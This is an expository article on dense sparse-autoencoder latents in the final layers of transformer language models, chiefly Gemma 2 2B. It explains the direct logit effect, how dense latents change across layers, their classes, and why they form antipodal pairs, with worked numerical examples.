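# Dense, high-frequency features in the final layers of transformer language models

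## How a transformer scores the next token, and what a dense feature is

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long vector of numbers and revise that vector through a stack of layers, or blocks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside a trained network, describe these vectors (the model's activations) in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents some property of the text or of the coming prediction. Researchers usually expect features to be sparse, meaning active on few tokens. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is irrelevant to most sentences.

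Dense features are exceptions, active on 10 to 50 percent of all tokens. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main tool for finding features, regularly finds them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) counted them in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that they become more numerous in the last two layers, just before the model produces its prediction. What a feature can do there depends on the arithmetic that turns the last block's output into probabilities.

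### From the last block to a probability

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. Each block then adds the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, the vector has 768 coordinates.

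After the last block comes the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the formula for the version called LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here x is the residual stream vector, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned weight vectors. Gemma models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add β, and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. In both versions, the length of x has almost no effect, so doubling x gives practically the same result.

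The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into scores. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Last, the softmax function converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σ exp(ℓ(s)), with the sum running over all tokens s in the vocabulary.

The network does all of this at every position, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand probability distributions. Training scores each one against the token that came next. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) points out that the vector that enters the network as the token at position i must leave it as a prediction of the token at position i + 1, so the layers have limited depth in which to make this change. The network must assign probabilities that sum to 1 across the whole vocabulary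 even when the next token is hard to predict, as in the middle of a serial number or after a word that almost anything could follow.

A first reason to expect some dense features is that information that helps with prediction in general is useful at every token position, so a model might well keep it in a fixed direction throughout. Sun and colleagues argue this for position in a sentence, which a model must track to predict when a full stop is due. The argument makes dense features plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular one reported by an SAE is real.

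### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a separate, much smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from a finished language model. It rests on the assumption, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set out in *Towards Monosemanticity*, that each activation vector is roughly a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. The stock can be larger than the number of coordinates because only a few of its members are in play at once. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, an SAE encodes a vector x and then rebuilds it:

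f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The entries of f(x) are the latents, and they far outnumber the coordinates of x. Each latent i has an encoder direction, which is a row of W_enc. The dot product of that row with x, plus a bias, determines whether the latent is active and how strongly. The function σ sets small and negative values to zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction d_i, a column of W_dec, which the SAE multiplies by the latent's activation f_i and adds to the reconstruction x̂.

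Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖². A dictionary with more entries than x has coordinates can rebuild x perfectly without finding any structure in it, so training also constrains L0, the number of latents active on a given token. Bricken and colleagues did this indirectly by penalising the sum of all activations (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks the activations of latents that stay active. Later designs control L0 more directly.

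*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the TopK function, which keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so the training loss needs no sparsity penalty.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) applied the JumpReLU function to SAEs. The function gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The loss adds a penalty proportional to L0, the number of active latents, so this number can differ from token to token.

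The SAE's position in the network also matters. Gao and colleagues trained theirs five sixths of the way through GPT-4 to catch many features before the network specialises in predicting the next token. That is sensible for most purposes, but it leaves out the layers where output features are likely to be. The main evidence for those layers comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the layers of the Gemma 2 models. Sun and colleagues used this collection for most of their work.

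A latent is part of the SAE, and for every dense latent it is an open question whether it matches any feature of the model itself. Bricken and colleagues did not say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence of their own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of mismatch in *A is for Absorption*. They studied how a broad latent ("math") splits into narrower ones ("algebra", "geometry") as the dictionary grows, and found that the way SAEs divide such hierarchies is not robust.

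Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may not match the directions the model uses. If a model uses two directions on nearly every token, any other two directions that span the same plane can reconstruct the activations equally well with suitable weights. Sparse features avoid this ambiguity because they mostly occur separately, so the SAE can learn each one from tokens where the other is absent. Dense features nearly always occur together, so an SAE can find the right plane but choose the wrong directions within it.

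### Activation density, and three meanings of "frequency"

A latent's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when this fraction exceeds 0.1. They took densities for the Gemma Scope SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. For the TopK SAEs they trained, they computed densities on 100 million tokens of C4, a corpus of web text.

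Density measures how often each latent is active, and L0 counts how many latents are active on each token. The densities of all latents therefore sum to the average L0, and the average density is the average L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. A TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 128 has an average density of 0.4 percent, so a latent with density 0.3 is active about 77 times as often as the average one. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, which Gao and colleagues also tried, the average is 25 percent and a dense latent is unremarkable. Dense latents are rare in ordinary SAEs. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06 percent, or fewer than 80 latents, had a density above 10 percent. The sparsity constraint allows dense latents because it limits how many latents are active on a token, not how often any one latent is active.

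The same direction can also have different densities in two SAEs with different activation thresholds. Almost every residual stream vector has some component along any given direction, and the activation function determines how large that component must be to count as "active". For this reason, when Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track position in the text, they ignored the threshold and measured the component of the residual stream along the decoder direction.

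Dense latents are often called "high-frequency latents", where frequency means how often the latent is active. Stolfo and colleagues use the word differently in "token frequency neurons", where it means how common a token is in a corpus. These two properties are independent, so a latent that is active on a third of all tokens might promote only rare words. The signal-processing sense of frequency, the rate at which something oscillates, is not part of the definition of a dense latent.

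### The direct logit effect

Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can work out what a single latent contributes to each logit. Take an SAE at the output of the last block. The vector there is

x = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + e

where the sum runs over the latents and e is the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Let r be the root mean square of x, u(t) the unembedding row of token t, and γ the learned weights of an RMSNorm. The logit of t is then u(t) · (γ ⊙ x) / r. Putting the sum in place of x splits the logit into one term per latent, plus terms for the bias and the error. The term for latent i is its direct logit effect on token t:

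f_i × [(γ ⊙ u(t)) · d_i] / r

The formula multiplies the token's unembedding row by the normalisation weights γ, takes the dot product with the decoder direction d_i, scales the result by the latent's activation and divides by r. Stolfo and colleagues multiply γ into the unembedding matrix beforehand ("folding"), which removes one step. LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of d_i's coordinates from each coordinate. The formula treats r as fixed at its value on that token, although r depends on every latent, and some late features act mainly by changing it.

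Suppose a model has two coordinates and three tokens, "tea", "top" and "sun", and let γ = (1, 2). A latent with decoder direction (1, 0) has activation 5, and the rest of the residual stream is (2, 1), so x = (7, 1). The mean of the squares 49 and 1 is 25, so r = 5. Dividing x by r gives (1.4, 0.2), and multiplying by γ gives (1.4, 0.4). The logits are the dot products of this vector with the three unembedding rows.

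| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Direct effect of the latent | Logit without it | Probability | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 1) | 1.8 | +1 | 0.8 | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| top | (1, 0) | 1.4 | +1 | 0.4 | 38.1% | 28.6% |
| sun | (−1, 2) | −0.6 | −1 | 0.4 | 5.2% | 28.6% |

For "tea" the direct effect is 5 × 1 × 1 / 5 = 1, and the other two follow in the same way. The columns "without it" keep r at 5. (If the model recomputed r for the remaining vector (2, 1), "tea" would go up to 64 percent instead of down to 43, so the proviso about r is no formality. In a real model, with thousands of coordinates, one latent usually has far less hold on r.)

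Adding 10 to every logit makes them 11.8, 11.4 and 9.4 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential grows by the same factor, exp(10), which cancels in the softmax. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the effects +1, +1, −1 are equivalent to +2, +2, 0 or to 0, 0, −2. This latent can therefore be described equally well as promoting words that start with "t" or as suppressing "sun". It multiplies the odds of "tea" against "sun" by exp(2), about 7.4, and leaves the odds of "tea" against "top" unchanged. If the activation doubled and r stayed the same, the factor would be exp(4), about 55. Stolfo and colleagues use the same fact to find components with little direct influence. They compute a neuron's contribution to every logit and take the variance across the vocabulary. A contribution that is nearly the same for all tokens has low variance and hardly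 changes the probabilities, however large it is.

### Reading a latent through the unembedding

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a vector from anywhere inside the network, as if it were the last one, to see which tokens score highest. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), by Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, applies it to the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Some latents promoted a recognisable set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing". Others split the entire vocabulary in two, according to whether a token starts with a space or with a capital letter. A list of the ten highest-scoring tokens can miss such a broad effect, so Bloom and Lin looked at the whole distribution of scores.

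They also warned that the direct effect of a latent is only part of its effect. No layers follow the output of the last block, but a vector from an SAE earlier in the network feeds into later attention layers and MLPs, whose outputs can add to the direct effect or undo it. *Query Lens* (2026) extends the logit lens to include these indirect effects. Even when a reading is correct, the scores reflect the unembedding matrix as well as the vector it is applied to, as *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out for lens methods generally. A token with an unusually long unembedding row will rank near the top or bottom for many unrelated directions.

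Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how well such scores predict what happens in a running model, using Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the final normalisation to each decoder direction without the rest of the residual stream, which they concede is an approximation. Under RMSNorm, this divides the direction by a different positive number than in the running model, so the order of the tokens stays the same but the size of the effect is wrong. Liu and Deng then picked up to 100 latents per layer whose top tokens formed a coherent group, set each one to zero on the prompt that activated it most, and recorded the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, but whose top tokens had no common theme.

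The chosen latent changed the logit more than its partner did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen latent and roughly 0.02 to 0.13 for the partner. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen latent, because both changes are measured on that latent's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the partner to affect. The trend with depth does not depend on the partner. In Gemma-2-9B the median change was 0.8 at layer 20, 3.5 at layer 35 and 7.1 at layer 40, close to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. Larger activations in late layers may account for some of the increase, but Liu and Deng did not separate out their contribution. Their sample also favours latents with a clear list of tokens and measures them at their strongest activation, whereas a dense latent is usually well below its peak.

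## How dense features change from the first layer to the last

Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, numbered 0 to 25, and Gemma Scope includes a separate SAE for the residual stream after each one. Sun and colleagues used the SAEs with 16,384 latents and computed the fraction of latents at each layer with a density above 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In layers 0 to 4, only the fractions above 0.05 and 0.1 spike briefly. All four fractions are nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23, and the number of dense latents rises in layers 24 and 25.

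Sun and colleagues attribute the early spikes to chance differences between SAE training runs. Most of the latents involved track parts of speech and are just above the density thresholds. If one SAE learned slightly lower activation thresholds than its neighbour, a batch of latents could move from a density of 0.09 to 0.11 without any difference in the model. The late rise could have a similar cause, since the comparison uses one SAE per layer, and an SAE with a higher average L0 will tend to have more latents above any given density. But the late dense latents also point in new directions, and many pass specific tests for a role in the output, which makes this explanation less likely.

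The study's text gives enough information to calculate the number of dense latents only for the last layer, layer 25. There, 21 dense latents promote or suppress tokens by their first letter. These make up 20 percent of the layer's dense latents, so the total is about 105, or 0.64 percent of the dictionary. Even after the rise, more than 99 percent of latents fall below the 0.1 threshold. But each of the 105 is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they account for more than ten of the active latents on an average token.

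### Comparing the directions

The number of dense latents could stay constant across layers even if the latents themselves all changed. Matching individual latents between layers is difficult because two SAEs can describe the same plane with different directions. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing subspaces. At each layer, they took the subspace spanned by the latents with density above 0.2, then computed the principal angles between these subspaces for every pair of layers.

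Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces with more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in subspace A and any vector in subspace B. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span A and B, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°. Sun and colleagues summarised each pair of layers by the median angle. A median near 0° means that at least half of the directions are nearly shared.

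The layers fall into three groups. Layers 0 to 4 share a dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and the dense subspaces of the last few layers are at large angles to those of all earlier layers. Between layers 5 and 9, the directions evidently change while the number of dense latents stays steady. The same groups appear, though less clearly, with a lower density threshold of 0.1.

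As a control, Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents per layer and found median angles near 90° throughout. This rules out that any set of latents would show the pattern, but it does not show that dense features persist longer than sparse ones. Random samples of 100 out of 16,384 latents at layers 12 and 13 would have few features in common, even if every feature carried over.

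The larger number of latents does not explain the large angles at the end. A bigger subspace has more room to contain a smaller one, so the angles would have fallen if new dense latents had joined the old ones. At least half of the earlier dense directions must have dropped out of the dense set. This is a little surprising because the residual stream is a running sum. Either the last blocks cancel some of what earlier layers added, or they add so much that the older content contributes less to the squared error an SAE is trained to minimise. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports a measurement relevant to the second explanation. In all 11 models it examined, the length of the vector that each MLP adds to the residual stream grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. Neither explanation has been tested directly in Gemma 2 2B.

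### What dense latents track at each depth

To find out what the dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues devised an automatic test for each of six classes. They chose the cutoffs to give an overview and did not expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the residual stream's component along the latent's decoder direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | above 0.4, positive or negative | Sentence and paragraph position mainly before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
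| Meaningful-word | How well the latent's activity matches a grouping of tokens into nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs against the rest (AUC) | above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Share of changes in topic, after steering, that go in the intended direction | above 0.75 | Middle layers |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | above 0.75 | One pair, found consistently |
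| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or 100 most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | at least 90 percent | Dense only in the final layer |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length that lies in the 10 directions the unembedding scales least | above 0.2 | Last layers |

The early classes describe the text the model has just read. Some position latents are active at the start of a sentence, others at the start of a paragraph. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted purely as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries. The meaningful-word latents separate words with content from words such as "the" and "in". For a yes-or-no grouping like this one, the AUC averages how often the grouping is right when the latent is active and how often it is right when the latent is inactive. Guessing gives 0.5,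 and many dense latents in early layers reach about 0.8.

The meaning of a context-binding latent seems to depend on the document. These latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one member of a layer-12 pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the residual stream toward one member of a pair while the model continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which member's passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered most reliably, the comparison was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. This difference would be expected if the direction marks whichever topic is currently active. Sun and colleagues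 concede that the latents might instead represent some general property too abstract to name.

Few dense latents are principal-component latents. Only one pair consistently covers most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The other dense latents have little of their length in that component, or even in the first five components together. This matters mainly because it means that most dense latents are not merely rebuilding the few directions of greatest variance, even though those directions do the most to reduce the reconstruction error. At layer 12, SAEs with other dictionary sizes and other values of L0 still had principal-component latents, but not many more of them. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues compared every decoder direction with the SAE's decoder bias, the fixed vector that the SAE adds to each reconstruction. They found a group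 of very dense latents aligned with the bias but did not make them a separate class. The bias may supply the average activation vector while the aligned latents correct its length from token to token, a correction that would be useful on almost every token.

Alphabet and nullspace latents are the late-layer classes of dense latents. Alphabet latents raise or lower the logits of tokens that start with a given letter, and some nullspace latents affect how confident the prediction is. At layer 25, 20 percent of the dense latents are alphabet latents and 40 percent are nullspace latents. Only 0.64 percent of latents overall are dense, but in the layer 25 SAE, 18 percent of alphabet latents (21 of 114) and 75 percent of nullspace latents are dense. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, so the rise that begins at layer 24 must initially come from nullspace latents or from latents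 that none of the tests recognise.

If the two late classes barely overlap, they cover about 60 percent of the dense latents at layer 25. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents across the whole model, so the last layer is better understood than most. However, passing a test explains only a little about a latent. Only the context-binding test intervenes in the model. The others measure correlations or alignment between weights, and removing some nullspace latents had almost no effect on the model's confidence.

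The alphabet and nullspace tests are also biased toward showing a shift to output, because both use the unembedding matrix, which acts on the residual stream only after the last block. An earlier latent could lead later layers to favour words with "t" but fail the alphabet test because its own direction did not line up with those words. The number of dense latents and the principal angles do not have this bias, and they also show a change in the last layers.

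### Why output signals might be dense

Sun and colleagues' argument that position is relevant at every token may also apply to the output. This is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. The network must make a prediction at every position, whatever the text is about. Every prediction has some level of confidence, and nearly every candidate token starts with some character.

The architecture gives a further reason to expect the change late. In the middle of the network, the vector at one position also holds information that later attention layers can move to other positions. After the last attention layer, the vector can affect only the prediction at its own position, so anything useful in it must be some kind of output signal. These signals need not be dense, because a model could instead use thousands of sparse features, each for one likely next word.

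The inference also has to explain why so many of these latents are active on only 10 to 50 percent of tokens, since a signal that mattered everywhere might be expected to be active everywhere. Part of the answer may be that an SAE's latents cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that goes both above and below its average takes two latents, each active only part of the time. A natural guess is that each alphabet latent is active where its letter is more likely than usual.

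The increase in dense latents could instead be an artifact of the SAE. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features rather than single features of the model. If the last layers contained many sparse features for particular next words, an SAE with a limited L0 might merge some of them, and the number of dense latents would rise without any dense signal in the model. The count alone is not enough to tell this apart from a real increase in dense features.

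### Density in other models

If dense latents become more common in late layers because every position needs a prediction, other language models should show the same rise. So far, dense latents appear to have been counted layer by layer only in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with one suite of SAEs. Researchers have since trained SAEs on every layer of many other models.

The closest comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on it and used activation density to check that training had gone well. Their target was for fewer than 2 percent of the latents in a dictionary to have a density above 0.1, which would allow about 650 in their smaller SAEs. They plot densities for layers 7, 15 and 23, so the last of these is eight layers short of the output. When they applied their SAEs to a version of Llama fine-tuned to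 follow instructions, the SAEs worked about as well as before at every layer except the last. They said this exception might be interesting but did not pursue it. It suggests that the vector just before the output is special in some way, but it is not direct evidence about density.

Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the suite that Sun and colleagues used, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its training discourages dense latents, which makes it a poor place to look for the rise. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added a term to the loss that penalises latents for being active too often, and report that an aggressive version of it eliminates every latent with a density above 0.1. A flat curve in such SAEs would result from the penalty and would not be evidence about the model.

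The SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models have no such penalty in their published training recipes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, provides TopK SAEs for all layers of seven models, with k set to 50 or 100, and focuses on practical uses such as steering a model's output and classifying toxic text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and measured how much a model's predictions suffer when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, the damage was small in the first two layers, rose sharply in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually shrank through layer 27. The sharp rise is close to where Gemma's first group of layers ends, which may be a coincidence. The curve shows no distinct change in the last two layers, but reconstruction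 quality is a poor guide to density. Running each of these SAEs on a large sample of text and recording how often every latent is active could supply the missing counts with fairly little compute.

Very active latents are common outside Gemma. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs from several model families, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents account for 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent. These figures pool all the SAEs, so they don't show whether the share grows with depth.

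Individual dense latents would be easier to follow through a model with a single SAE trained on the residual stream of all layers at once. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, for Gemma 2 2B among other models. Because the layers share one dictionary, a latent keeps its identity from layer to layer. Over a large sample of text, a typical latent was active at several layers, but on any one token it was often active at only one. Lawson and colleagues studied the layers at which latents are active, but not how many tokens they are active on, so how the activity of dense latents varies across layers still needs to be measured.

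### The last stages of inference

Other measurements do show that the final layers of many models behave differently from the middle ones. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes that a language model works in four stages. The first layers combine tokens into larger units (detokenization), and the next ones build up features of the text (feature engineering). In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many neurons each raise the probability of some candidate tokens, and their effects add up to a prediction. In the last stage, residual sharpening, other neurons suppress what is irrelevant and so finalise the prediction. The evidence for ensembling is that neurons that promote sets of tokens become more common at about the depth where the model's provisional prediction starts to approach its final one. The paper presents ensembling as a hypothesis, and residual sharpening as a speculation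 based on the rise of suppressing neurons and the large MLP outputs near the end.

Alphabet latents would suit the ensembling stage, since each makes a broad group of tokens more or less likely, but the rise in dense latents seems to come too late to match that stage well. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families short stories about relatives that ended just before a word such as "daughter" or "grandson", and applied the logit lens at every layer. In all of the models, words for family relations had become very likely by about two thirds of the way through. In a 26-layer model, that is around layer 17, well within the layers where Gemma's number of dense latents is constant. If Gemma behaves like these models, it can form most of a prediction without additional dense latents, and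 the rise is related to later processing.

In almost all of those models, the probability of the family words dipped again in the final layers, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens, fell at first and then rose. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be adjusting the distribution so that the model is not overconfident. Late features that set confidence would be suited to such an adjustment, and they would need to act on a large share of tokens. So far, the two sets of findings match only in timing. Curth and colleagues looked at one position in one type of story, did not include Gemma and did not use SAEs, and the logit lens can give misleading results for layers before the last. Testing for a connection would require removing the late dense latents from a model and checking whether the final rise in entropy disappears.

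## Why one dense signal appears as two opposite latents

An ordinary SAE's latents are never negative, so it usually uses two latents with opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be above or below its average, such as the confidence of a prediction. Sun and colleagues found that most of the densest latents belong to such antipodal pairs.

All the common SAE designs rule out negative latents. TopK alone could let some through if fewer than k values were positive, so Gao and colleagues added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This hardly changed the training curves, because the k largest values are almost always positive. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, 2026) derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single optimisation problem with different penalties on the latents, all of which are infinite for negative values.

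The restriction makes sense for a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, since a text can mention the bridge or not, and mentioning it has no opposite. It works poorly for a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

### A signal with two signs

Suppose a model stores a quantity s along a unit vector d, so that the residual stream contains s·d, and s follows a standard normal distribution across tokens. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 can represent the positive values with a latent A whose encoder and decoder directions are both d. A's encoder computes s, and A outputs this value if it is above 0.5. When s is −1.2, A is inactive. A second latent, B, uses −d for both directions. Its encoder computes −s, which is 1.2, so B is active and contributes 1.2·(−d) = −1.2d, which matches the component in the residual stream.

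| Value of s | Activation of A | Activation of B | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4d |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2d |

A standard normal value is above 0.5 about 31 percent of the time and below −0.5 equally often. Each latent is therefore active on about 31 percent of tokens. The two are never active together, so neither is active on the remaining 38 percent. The values they miss are small, so the pair loses only 3 percent of the variance of s. Without B, and with everything else unchanged, the SAE would lose just over half of that variance.

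Each latent would be active on half of all tokens with a threshold of 0, and on 16 percent with a threshold of 1. With a threshold above about 1.28, neither latent would count as dense.

An SAE could also represent s with a single latent by using its decoder bias. If the bias contained −3d, one latent could output s + 3, but it would be active on 99.9 percent of tokens, with an average activation of about 3. The pair is active on 62 percent of tokens, and its two activations add up to 0.7 on average. A sparsity constraint therefore favours the pair, whether it limits the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. The pair takes up one more dictionary entry, which matters little when there are 16,384.

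### Measuring the pairs

To find such pairs in real SAEs, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder direction e_i and decoder direction d_i, it is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Latents A and B have a cosine of −1 for both their encoders and their decoders, so each scores 1. Two latents with opposite decoders but perpendicular encoders would score 0 as a pair, because they would respond to unrelated things.

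Neither cosine can exceed 1 in size, so a score above 0.9 requires both to exceed 0.9 in size. Near-duplicate latents would also score highly, because the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approach 1 only when both cosines are close to −1. A score above 0.9 therefore puts each pair of directions within 26° of exact opposition. Chance would not produce this, since the cosine between two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream is typically about 0.02 in size.

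The score rises strongly with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 score over 0.9. Scores vary more among less dense latents, including within groups such as the last layer's alphabet latents. Dense latents therefore tend strongly to be paired, but a latent can be dense without being paired.

The same trend appears in three other SAEs. Two are TopK SAEs that Sun and colleagues trained, one on layer 11 of GPT-2 (the last layer of the small version) and one on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The third is a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, well before the output. Pairing therefore occurs in more than one model, with more than one activation function, and outside the final layers. But all of these SAEs have non-negative latents, so we cannot tell from them whether requiring latents to be non-negative causes the pairing.

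Two earlier workshop papers, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported the pairs. The second also reports that most dense latents are never active on the same token as their opposite, as in the worked example, and that SAEs with different random starting weights learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Which lines the pairs cover may therefore be partly arbitrary.

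Two opposite latents lie along a single line, so if all of the roughly 105 dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B belonged to pairs, they would cover only about 53 lines. The latents in an exact pair have opposite decoder directions, so in their direct effects on the logits, one suppresses the tokens that the other promotes.

Experiments that intervene on the model also have to account for the partner latent. Setting only latent A to zero would remove the signal where s is high but leave it where s is low. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with context-binding latents, they first removed the residual stream's component in the subspace spanned by both members of the pair. They then added the chosen member's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the same text. In their experiment on latents related to prediction entropy, they tested only one latent from each pair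 because the other would have given nearly the same result.

### What an optimal dictionary does with one dimension

It is not obvious that two latents are always the best way to represent a line. If a signal had a small cluster of extreme values, an SAE might do better by giving that cluster its own latent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that it would not, for an idealised SAE that minimises the average over all tokens of

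‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ Σ z_i, with every z_i ≥ 0 and every column of W of length 1

Here x is the activation vector, W contains the decoder directions, b is the decoder bias and z contains the latents' activations. The constant λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. There is no encoder, so z takes the values that minimize the loss for each x.

Dorrell derives this result by solving the conditions that any optimum of the problem must satisfy, but there is also a shorter argument. In one dimension, a decoder direction of length 1 can only be +1 or −1, so a third latent must duplicate one of the first two. The penalty depends on the total activation, so splitting an activation of 5 between two duplicates does not change the penalty. A third latent therefore cannot reduce the loss, even if some values are extreme.

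Whether the optimum uses one latent or two depends on the bias b. When λ is very small, the reconstruction is almost perfect, and the best b is the one that minimises the total activation. This total is the sum of the distances between the data values and b, which is smallest when b is the median. One latent then represents the values above the median and the other those below. If more than half of the data share the lowest value, that value is the median, so nothing lies below it and one latent is enough.

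If a signal has the values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 on five tokens, its median is 0, and a single latent is active on two of the five tokens, or 40 percent. If the values are instead 0, 0, 4, 5 and 6, a single latent with its bias at 0 would be active on 60 percent of tokens, with a total activation of 15. Moving the bias to the median, 4, requires a second latent for the two zeros but reduces the total to 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 11. The optimal dictionary therefore splits the signal between two latents, each active on 40 percent of tokens. According to Dorrell, a signal that differs from its minimum on less than half of the data gets one latent, and a signal that differs from it more often gets an antipodal pair. Simulations confirmed this.

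The theory also implies that neither latent can be active on more than 50 percent of tokens, because at most half of the values can be above the median and at most half below it. This may explain why so many dense latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens even if the underlying signal matters on all of them. A larger λ lowers the densities further, because tokens whose signal is within λ of the bias activate neither latent. For a standard normal signal and λ = 0.5, each latent is active on 31 percent of tokens, as in the JumpReLU example, but the penalty also shrinks every activation by 0.5.

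Dorrell says that this ceiling matches what Sun and colleagues found, but they also mention studies in which some latents were active on more than half of all tokens. Such latents suggest that real SAEs depart from the theory's assumptions, though they do not refute it.

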